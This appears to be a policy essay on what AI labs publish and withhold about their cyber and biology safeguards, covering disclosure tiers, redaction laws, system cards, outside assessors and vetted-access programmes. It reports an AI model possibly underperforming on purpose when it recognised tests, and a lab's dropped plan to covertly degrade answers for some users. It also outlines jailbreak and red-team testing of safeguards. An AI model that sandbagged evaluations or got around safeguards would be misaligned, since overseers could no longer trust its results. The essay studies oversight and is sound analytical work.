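It is harder to decide when to publish failure records. Software companies generally practice what security experts call coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. Hall and colleagues describe the eventual publication as widely accepted, because it informs everyone affected and teaches other designers what to avoid. A software repair usually closes the hole for anyone who installs it, but when lab A repairs its filter, the same jailbreak may keep working at lab C for months. Publishing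 as soon as A has made its repair would therefore be too early.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum drew up a similar scheme in 2025, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, based on discussions with its member companies and outside experts. It covers tests of how much a model could help someone cause biological harm, not tests of the safeguards, so the comparison is inexact.

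| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, outline of the method, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, including governments, chosen researchers and other AI developers | Detailed methods, full threat scenarios, ways of drawing out a model's abilities |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets |

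The Forum and the classifier table agree on publishing outlines of methods and headline results, and on keeping threat details within a trusted circle. They differ most over weaknesses. The Forum would share details of a specific weakness only with those who need them to make a decision, such as the developer, the company deploying the model, the evaluator and national security bodies. It doesn't list other developers, although a lab whose model has the same weakness also has a decision to make. The Forum would let trusted networks know that a model can be exploited, but not which model or how. It would allow wider release once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months. Release after a set period is risky if other labs haven't fixed the same jailbreak.

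The brief is mainly concerned with information hazards and what it calls attention hazards, the danger of drawing notice to a possible misuse. It also includes commercial reasons for secrecy, without clearly separating them from the hazards. The Forum places detailed methods in Tier 2 if they are too sensitive or too proprietary to publish, and its example of something proprietary is a test that a company built for itself. Tier 2 suits hazardous information, but it includes competing developers, so it would do little for a company that feared copying.

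The brief's case for keeping training data private has the same problem. It gives misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards as joint reasons for keeping secret the data that made a model better at a biology test. If the worry is misuse, the company could share the data with a national security agency, and perhaps with another lab. If the worry is competition, it could share the data with an independent auditor. A reader who knows only that the data belongs in Tier 3 can't tell which of these disclosures the company should agree to.

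Many of the Forum's experts thought that developers should publicly describe the techniques they use to draw out a model's full abilities, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. The experts did not reach consensus, so the brief keeps the details in Tier 2, though it allows that a company might publish the number of hours it spent on the attempt.

Some of them also argued that companies should be more open when they claim that a model can't do something dangerous, and should keep most harmful details private once the model has crossed a danger threshold. Keeping the dangerous details private is sensible, but the strongest models have now crossed such thresholds, so the public would get the least detail about the models that most need checking. Publishing how often the safeguards catch and miss dangerous requests would reduce some of this problem without revealing any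 biology.

### Microsoft's tiered release

An October 2025 paper in *Science* shows that a company can set up such tiers for real data. Researchers at Microsoft and partner organisations had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA manufacturers' screening missed them. They kept this confidential while they worked with the manufacturers on fixes, and went public only after companies had widely adopted the fixes. They also had to decide what to do with the data and code, which other scientists would need to check the work but an attacker could use.

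The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement that the journal then accepted. A separate non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the withheld material and sorts it by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Researchers who want access give their name, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything.

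Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the tiered access system indefinitely, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. IBBIS can release material more widely when the danger has passed. According to Microsoft, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard before.

Applicants can be refused because of who they are or what they intend to do with the data, but an employee of a competing company could qualify for access. Having IBBIS decide also makes it harder for Microsoft to turn someone away for commercial reasons. This was an easy case in one respect, because Microsoft doesn't sell DNA and had little to lose if competitors learned from the study.

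A lab could adopt the same arrangement for the full text of a biology policy or for a set of dangerous test questions. It would work less well for a live classifier, which may change every few weeks, because an applicant who waited for a committee would receive an old version. The arrangement also depends on the committee's judgement and on people keeping their promises, and a signed agreement does little after a leak.

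### What state law allows labs to black out

California and New York have passed laws that require large labs to publish some of this material but let them redact parts of it. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require a safety framework explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. New York's law requires somewhat more, since the company must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

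California and New York have nearly identical rules on redaction. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the publication section of the RAISE Act, contains the same list. Both laws require the developer to describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

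The laws name trade secrets and public safety as different grounds for redaction but treat them the same way. Both appear in a single sentence, and a redaction on either ground hides the text from the same readers for as long as the developer thinks necessary. Neither law requires a developer to mark each redaction with its ground. The duty to justify redactions may lead developers to do so if regulators insist, but a company could still describe a whole batch as protecting "trade secrets and public safety", and readers could not tell which ground applied to each redaction.

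New York's original text, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, distinguished the grounds for secrecy more clearly. It had separate lettered items for public safety, trade secrets, and the privacy of employees and customers. Public safety counted only as far as the developer could reasonably predict the risk. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed that version in December 2025 and the amendment that replaced it in March 2026. The amendment dropped the privacy item and the limit on public safety, and added cybersecurity and national security. Even the original attached the same consequences to every ground.

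The laws distinguish better between audiences. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and developers must report serious safety incidents. Both states exempt the summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, and California limits access to the summaries to officials with a specific need. The government therefore gets information that the public doesn't, but only on those two subjects. The redaction clauses don't give officials, auditors or other labs a right to read the blacked-out parts of a published framework, though a state attorney general investigating a false statement would presumably ask for them.

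A small change would fix much of this. A developer could label each redaction with the reason for it. If the reason is to protect a trade secret, the developer could show the text to the state or an independent auditor on request. If the reason is public safety, the developer could also offer the text to other labs that can protect it. A company that states its real reasons would lose very little by doing this.

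## What labs publish about their safeguards and what they withhold

Labs describe their safeguards mainly in system cards. California's law requires a report with each new model but lets the company decide much of the detail, so one lab can publish pages of refusal rates and another only a sentence.

When Stein-Perlman compared four labs in August 2025, he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had each outlined a reasonable plan built around classifiers, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published far less. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but its report didn't specify that they blocked bad answers. xAI wrote that it had deployed "filters" against biological and chemical weapons but didn't explain what they were. It also claimed that Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests without a jailbreak and 1% with one, yet the model answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. Stein-Perlman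 acknowledged that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose.

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 documents with older ones from the other three labs. Google DeepMind and xAI have released newer models since, so their rows show their position in 2025. The Meta row is based on the Llama 4 model card.

| Lab and model | Are cyber and biology safeguards described? | Catch and over-refusal rates? | Outside tests? | Admitted failures? |
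|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 (June to November 2026) | Yes, with a list of the cyber harms that its classifiers do and don't target | Partly; over-refusal mostly as a change from the previous version | Yes, including a partial bypass by the UK AI Security Institute | Yes, filters that catch harmless requests |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 (September and November 2026) | Yes, layer by layer, without the detailed biological threat scenarios | Yes for biology, from SecureBio | Yes, by several named organisations | Yes, new jailbreaks and weaker jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 |
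| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Barely | No | None mentioned by Stein-Perlman | None mentioned by Stein-Perlman |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | Barely | Only the 0% and 1% claims | No published results | None mentioned by Stein-Perlman |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | Mostly tests of the model's abilities | No | No named outside results | General warnings only |

Meta made the older kind of safety claim, that Llama 4 wasn't capable enough to make a catastrophic cyberattack plausible. Anyone can download Llama 4 and run it elsewhere, so filters on Meta's own computers couldn't have supported a stronger claim.

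The two labs that published most in 2025 have since added a good deal, including descriptions of their cyber safeguards. Stein-Perlman's comparison covered only biology, because that was the danger the labs had acknowledged. When Fable 5 came back on sale in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of the harms its cyber classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, along with an early draft of its scale for rating jailbreaks. Attackers can read that list, but security teams can use it to work out which of their tasks the classifiers will interrupt, and outside experts can argue that Anthropic blocks too much or too little.

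OpenAI has also admitted a fall in jailbreak resistance. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on safeguards and on threat modelling, the work of setting out how an attacker might use the model. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's statement that, after seeing resistance fall, it adjusted when both new models refuse high-risk requests. He credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thinks the adjustment only partly fixed the problem. A customer who knew only that version 6.2 followed version 6 would probably have assumed that resistance had improved.

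### Why one lab's thin report affects the others

Three of the four labs in Stein-Perlman's comparison, all but xAI, had reserved the right to weaken their safeguards, or not to adopt them, if other developers lacked comparable safeguards. OpenAI's version is the strictest. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, publicly admit that it is adjusting its own, keep them more protective than the rival's, and share information showing that they are.

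OpenAI could hardly do any of this based on a rival's single sentence about "filters". It would have to test the rival's model itself or guess. Google DeepMind wrote that its mitigations would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether they did. Labs with policies like these need to know what safeguards their competitors use. A lab that hides its safeguards makes it easier for the others to assume it has none and relax their own.

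### A safeguard that users could not see

In June 2026 Anthropic announced in the card for Fable 5 that it would use a safeguard without users' knowledge. The safeguard was aimed at people using the model to develop rival frontier models. Zvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic planned to change these users' prompts or steer the model's internal activity in a narrow set of cases so that it would help less. Cyber and biology requests would instead visibly go to a weaker model.

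Customers objected strongly, and within 48 hours Anthropic dropped the hidden version and made every such intervention visible. They could object only because Anthropic had published the plan. If it had kept quiet, users might have taken months to notice that some answers were worse than they should be. The case resembles the tar pitting that the Frontier Model Forum has described, except that this safeguard would have protected Anthropic from competitors as well as the public from dangerous models.

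### What the published rates leave out

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic did not state what share of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cyber, but these figures imply about three-quarters if nearly all the blocks were for cyber or biology, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

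But readers can't calculate how many requests Fable 5.2 still blocks from these percentages, because Anthropic gives the change and not the starting point. A fall in blocks also doesn't show that the filter has become more accurate, since a filter that let more dangerous requests through would also block less. Anthropic's more important claim is that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but Help Net Security's account gives no figure for it.

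OpenAI gives more figures, but each measures something narrower than it may appear to. OpenAI ran its published jailbreak tests on Astra alone, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. The 98.2% refusal rate on severe biology jailbreaks therefore covers only the model, and the whole system should do better. The rate is also per prompt, and an attacker can send many. If each of 40 independent attempts had a 1.8% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 52%. Real attempts are not independent, and account monitoring would probably interrupt an attacker long before the fortieth.

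A second OpenAI test accounts for persistence. An automated attacker prompts the model over several turns and adapts to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. The result still doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to get past every layer at once, which is the figure an outsider would most like to have.

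The UK AI Security Institute has come closest to measuring how robust these safeguards are. According to SC Media, its testers needed a few hours with the launch version of Fable 5 to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days they had extended it to malicious tasks in which the model used tools over several steps, but they never completed a long malicious task. The institute warned that its testing window was short and its methods new to this setting, so the times do not measure robustness. The testers also described which kinds of attack worked. The public learned through Anthropic, in much less detail, that American testers had found the same model's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

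Outside tests can also give different results from the lab's own. OpenAI's tests of biological ability suggested that GPT-6.2 Astra had barely advanced on GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Zvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and did worse than it could have, deliberately or not. OpenAI did report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, but his explanation is a guess, and different tests of a complicated subject could easily give different results anyway. OpenAI published all the results, so readers could at least see that the question was open.

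Labs publish their test scores more readily than the scores that would lead them to a different conclusion. For Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic asked expert teams to work on hard biology scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's next biology threshold. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The same complaint applies to Anthropic's cyber threshold. Publishing such a number in advance would not help attackers, and would make it harder for a company to move its threshold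 after seeing the results.

Some of the omissions in these documents are easy to defend. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both. OpenAI published how long this took: 12 hours for the operating system and 41 in all for the browser's official release. It reported the flaws to the software's maintainers but did not publish the products' names, their configurations or how the attacks worked. OpenAI says it withheld these details because some systems may remain unpatched. That reason will no longer apply once they are patched, so outsiders can later ask OpenAI whether it has released the rest.

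### What staff have reported about unpublished work

System cards don't cover research that labs keep to themselves, so the public evidence about it comes mostly from journalists and former staff. *On closed-door AI safety research* collected much of this evidence in 2025. All of it is more than a year old, and little of it concerns cyber or biology safeguards specifically.

Google DeepMind provides the clearest sign of a commercial motive. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers told them the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or that made its Gemini models look worse or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.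 One former scientist said the company now cared more about products than about publishing results for the public good.

The embargo's fixed length supports this account, because a commercial secret loses its value as rivals catch up, while instructions for making a pathogen remain just as dangerous. But the embargo covered strategic work in general, and the article doesn't establish that Google DeepMind held back a method for stopping misuse. Concern for Gemini's image is also different from a fear of copying, since a paper that exposes a weakness in a company's own product may give a rival nothing to build with.

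Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that it "really should do more to get it out there". He listed bioweapons among the practical risks that staff worked on. He didn't say why the work went unpublished, and the company could have been too busy to write papers or could have been guarding its secrets.

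Other staff described different experiences. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its work relevant to extinction risk, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he met such pushback on several projects. A former policy researcher said that publishing required more and more steps. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI and has since been disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. These accounts are compatible, since a company can treat its teams differently. Pushback against drawing attention to a risk looks more like fear of bad publicity than fear of competitors.

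The two Anthropic researchers who spoke to the essay's writer both said the company leans towards publishing, but they mentioned different drawbacks. The first, in late 2023, left the impression that Anthropic considered a paper's dangers and its commercial cost. The second, more recently, mentioned the effort of writing the work up. Two secondhand accounts from people who chose to talk cannot show how often Anthropic decided not to publish.

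The essay leaves out successful jailbreaks and weaknesses in safeguards because its writer accepts that labs have good reason not to publish them. It therefore can't show whether labs also use the danger of misuse as an excuse not to publish. It does support the narrower conclusion that a commercial motive influenced publication at Google DeepMind in 2025, and that lack of time probably explains much of what else went unpublished.

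### What labs have given away

Labs sometimes publish work that a rival could use, as Anthropic did with its classifier designs. While testing Astra, OpenAI found a fault in the grading of a public cybersecurity benchmark, built a better grader and reported the improvement to the people who run the benchmark. OpenAI gave up very little by doing this, and it will make other labs' published scores more reliable as well as its own.

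Several companies have also released safety models that anyone can download. The most relevant is Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts requests and answers into categories of harm. The third version has a category for weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. It includes hacking in a broad category of non-violent crime and has a separate category for attempts to abuse a tool that runs code.

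Llama Guard, a released tool, covers both subjects, but it's a general filter. It can catch a person who openly asks how to make a biological weapon. The hard cases for a frontier lab look like the failing virus experiment, where the request sounds like ordinary science and the filter has to distinguish dangerous help from safe help. Llama Guard's short category descriptions don't make that distinction, so using it for that purpose would require a far more detailed policy and examples to train it on.

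In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that judge messages against whatever written policy the user supplies. A small lab could write a policy on virology or exploit-writing and start filtering at once. The approach resembles the slower of the two filters that check all of Astra's conversations. But OpenAI didn't release its own biology or cyber rules or its labelled examples, and it warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

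OpenAI could have released the harmless examples without helping attackers, and a large public set of them would help any small lab avoid over-refusal.

### Letting an outsider read it

A lab can also show an independent assessor what it won't publish and let the assessor publish conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publishing rights.

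METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, gives the best view of what labs publish and withhold in practice, though it examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not misuse. With access to internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

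Anthropic acted consistently with its stated reason for redacting the evidence by showing it to METR. Whether that reason was sincere is harder to judge, because evidence that would help others build stronger models faster is both a danger to the public and a valuable trade secret. Anthropic could have redacted it for either reason or both.

The conclusions that remained were still useful, because readers who hadn't seen the redacted evidence could use them to follow the argument over Mythos 5.2 and take a side. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, and the company released the model four days after METR's report without judging that it had reached the threshold. Zvi argued that the published estimates didn't allow such confidence. He pointed to an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28, and noted that 32 of 100 reruns of the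 calculation came out at 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

METR also reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the company's right to redact did not stop METR from disagreeing publicly. But access to the company doesn't guarantee thorough testing. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR separately tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic sold, and Zvi thinks METR could run so few tests that its findings were close to anecdotal.

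OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four embedded assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, while Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

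None of the four specialises in biological weapons or cyberattacks. In those areas both labs still rely mainly on outside organisations, such as SecureBio, Irregular and the UK institute, that test a model for a limited time. An embedded assessor could check things that a visiting tester can't, such as whether the filters run on every product or how many alarms went unreviewed. In 2025 Stein-Perlman found some companies' safeguards adequate if enabled, but could not tell whether they were always enabled.

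### What a blacked-out passage reveals

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if companies can prove their quality at no cost, buyers should treat silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose four labs' filters catch 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of dangerous requests, and customers assume any lab that publishes nothing catches the average, 60%. The two best labs gain by publishing. Customers then assume 40% for the other two, so the lab at 50% publishes as well, and customers can tell that the remaining lab is the worst.

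A lab's silence is weaker evidence of weak safeguards when strong labs also have a reason to stay silent. Suppose half of all labs have weak safeguards, and 80% of the weak labs withhold their catch rates but only 20% of the strong ones do. If a lab withholds its catch rate, an outsider should raise the chance that it is weak from 50% to 80%. But if weak and strong labs alike almost always withhold the wording of jailbreaks that worked, an outsider learns almost nothing about a lab's safeguards when it does so.

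An outsider should be most suspicious when a lab withholds information that would be safe to publish, such as its filters' overall catch and over-refusal rates or whether the filters run on every product. Leaving out a threat scenario or exploit is weak evidence of anything, since publishing it could be dangerous. Reported failures also need careful reading, because a lab that reports five jailbreaks may have searched harder than one that reports none.

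Readers can see that a redacted passage exists and roughly what it is about, but they can't tell whether it would strengthen or undermine the published conclusion. An assessor who has read the original can tell, and can often say so without revealing the contents. METR's statement that Anthropic had removed most of the most informative evidence already helps, because it warns readers that they can't check the estimate. A lab that wanted readers to trust its redactions could ask the assessor to say whether the removed material supports the conclusion and whether the lab's stated reason for removing it is true.

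## When the safeguard is also a product: restricted access to cyber and biology models

When a lab restricts access to a model with dangerous cyber or biology abilities, it decides who may use those abilities and usually charges them for it. The vetting that keeps attackers out also determines which companies can buy access, so the safeguard both protects the public and divides up the market. This makes restricted access the hardest safeguard to classify as either a competitive advantage or shared risk management.

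Anthropic's strongest products, Mythos and Fable, are still the same model, but Mythos has looser filters, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's page for the latest version. Mythos customers are therefore mostly paying for looser safeguards.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reports that the company had privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year.

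According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were three cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), three sellers of security products (Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike), the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, and also Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Google trains rival frontier models, and a company that cared only about keeping its edge would be unlikely to give Google its best model at launch. But Google, like Amazon and Microsoft, also distributes Claude through its cloud services.

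Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per member if the first 50 or so had shared them equally. It gave another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

The programme grew quickly. On June 2, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations and reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) describes newcomers in power, water, healthcare and communications, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access. A week later Anthropic replaced the preview with Mythos 5. The June export controls interrupted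 access, which returned first to a set of US organisations.

Mythos 5.2, released in November, costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than the preview. It also costs less than Fable 5.1, the unrestricted model from a few months earlier, for which Anthropic charged $10 and $50. So Anthropic no longer seems to charge extra for the restricted version, but it gains sales that Fable's filters would otherwise have blocked.

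### What an applicant goes through

Since October, most security teams have applied through a wider scheme, which Anthropic's customer guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, explains in detail. Suppose the applicant is a small firm of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the security flaws.

An administrator applies once for the whole firm, giving its legal name, address and registration number and describing its work. The firm states that it meets a list of security requirements, including phishing-resistant logins, background checks and company-controlled devices. It then has to show that it does the work it describes. Accreditation as a testing company would be enough. Without accreditation, the firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report,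 contract or client reference.

Anthropic offers three levels of access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Security teams, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Testing firms and in-house teams that attack systems with permission | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids |
| What it unlocks | Analysing malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | Writing exploits and attack tools | Research into the most severe techniques |
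| Open to individuals | Yes | No | No |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, and currently longer | None |

The penetration testers would want Red Team Access, and if they qualify for Defense Access, they could use that until Red Team Access is approved. Approval covers only work on their own systems, so they need another approval to serve clients. Their staff could then use Claude on a client's network and hand over a finished report, but the client could not prompt the model or see its raw answers.

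Members must normally let Anthropic keep a record of their traffic, though some are exempt. For both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic keeps the record for 30 days. The rules at every level forbid extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations.

An earlier October edition of the *Cyber Verification Program* guide said Anthropic could refuse an organisation if its main business was not defensive, if Anthropic could not confirm its identity, or if a government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. None of these grounds is commercial, and each would apply equally to Anthropic's friends and competitors. But an applicant has only Anthropic's word for which ground it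 used, except at the top level, where the US government takes part in the review.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has two levels, and each removes a different layer of protection. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to do specialised security work and refuse less of it.

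To compare them, OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often each model complied. Sol with its normal safeguards complied with 1.5% of them. Removing the filters raised this only to 2%, because Sol's training still made it refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had frustrated security researchers. An approved tester who needs to write exploits would therefore gain almost nothing from Blue.

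The specialised model does not outperform Sol on every test. It beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, partly because its reports were shorter. Sol also performed best on a harder exploit test with a limited number of steps. Much of what Red customers get is a model that refuses fewer of their requests.

OpenAI checks identity, monitors use and requires customers to state in writing that their work is authorised. Since September 1 it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware key, a small physical device that a thief can't copy remotely. This makes it harder for a criminal who can't pass the checks to steal the account of someone who did.

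Security companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can also build these models into what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it held back advanced functions such as exploit writing and planned to open them later to trusted Daybreak users, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

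### Access to biology models

OpenAI began selling GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research, in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it was available only to selected organisations that work to improve health, do legitimate research and have strong security. Customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute, a research organisation.

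Organisations that need less can apply to use OpenAI's general models with fewer biology restrictions, under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant must have a research purpose that fits its institution's mission. It must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against abuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

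These terms also make the customer pay third-party claims for damages if someone breaks the rules using its login. This shifts some of the cost of an accident to an organisation that could have prevented it, though a small biotechnology company could never cover the damage from an epidemic.

The graduate student with the failing virus experiment could not get this access alone, because OpenAI's form is for organisations. An independent security researcher, however, can join both Daybreak and Anthropic's Defense Access. Part of the reason may be that many people who repair software work alone, while people doing legitimate work with dangerous viruses normally belong to an institution.

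Anthropic was slower to open biology access. In September, it announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, designed with the US government, which lets professionals use Mythos for research and development. The program had enrolled a first group of participants. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the same program.

### Whether the two fields really differ

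Cyber safeguards are arguably closer to a competitive advantage, and biological ones closer to shared risk management. Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so nearly every large company has a legitimate reason to want a model that has it. JPMorganChase, for example, gains directly when a model finds a hole in the bank's systems. Few organisations need help growing a dangerous virus, so a lab loses little business by refusing everyone else.

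Testing is also easier in cybersecurity. An AI lab can give a model a copy of some software and see within hours whether its exploit works, and a customer can repeat the test. Testing in biology requires a physical laboratory. Anthropic sent protein designs from Mythos 5.1 to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designed proteins bound to their target, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical. Nobody could responsibly run the equivalent experiment for a weapon, so AI labs rely on expert judgement and paper exercises. This gives them weaker evidence about where the danger starts, and so a reason to set broader restrictions.

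But those protein designs are also the best counterexample. Designing a protein that sticks to a target is an early step in making many drugs, and drug companies will pay for it. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery and that researchers objected to its broad filters, which Anthropic later kept in place for drug-development questions. As in cybersecurity, a lab that can admit drug companies without admitting attackers therefore wins customers that a rival with cruder safeguards must turn away.

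Labs do not always charge for their cyber and biology models. Much of the world's software depends on open-source code maintained by unpaid volunteers. Fixing a flaw in that code protects everyone who uses it, but the volunteers can't afford frontier models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a fund of $35 million in credits for this work. In biology, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for work such as tracking outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures.

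Cyber and biology each contain a mixture of skills, and who would pay for a skill is a better guide than which field it belongs to.

| | Honest buyers will pay | Valuable to the public, but few can pay | Few or no honest buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Writing exploits for authorised tests | Repairing software that volunteers maintain | Destroying data on a mass scale |
| Biology | Designing proteins for new drugs | Building tools to detect and contain outbreaks | Growing a dangerous virus |

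Labs' practice mostly matches the table. They sell the skills on the left to vetted customers, subsidise some of the work in the middle, and forbid the skills on the right or limit them to very few users. Labs have the strongest commercial reason to keep a method secret when it lets them sell the skills on the left safely. They have little commercial reason to hide how they block the skills on the right, though they may still have to keep the details from attackers.

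### The head start for defenders

Labs defend selective access mainly as a way to gain time. Anthropic says Glasswing members could find and repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The lag of four to seven months between closed and downloadable models suggests that such a period exists. Kimi K3, the strongest of the downloadable models described earlier, appeared 100 days after Glasswing began, and its weights were released later.

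Members found 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, which suggests that they used the time. But that is about 200 per member, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it. If an average member repaired ten a week, an invented but not unreasonable figure, it would need 20 weeks to repair them all, longer than the 14 weeks between the launches of Glasswing and Kimi K3. Anthropic's total counts only the flaws members found, so it can't show how much safer they became.

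OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and together they could let an attacker get past one of its protections. OpenAI told Google, which fixed a serious flaw. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a widely used operating system, and OpenAI was still working with others to fix them when it announced the result in August.

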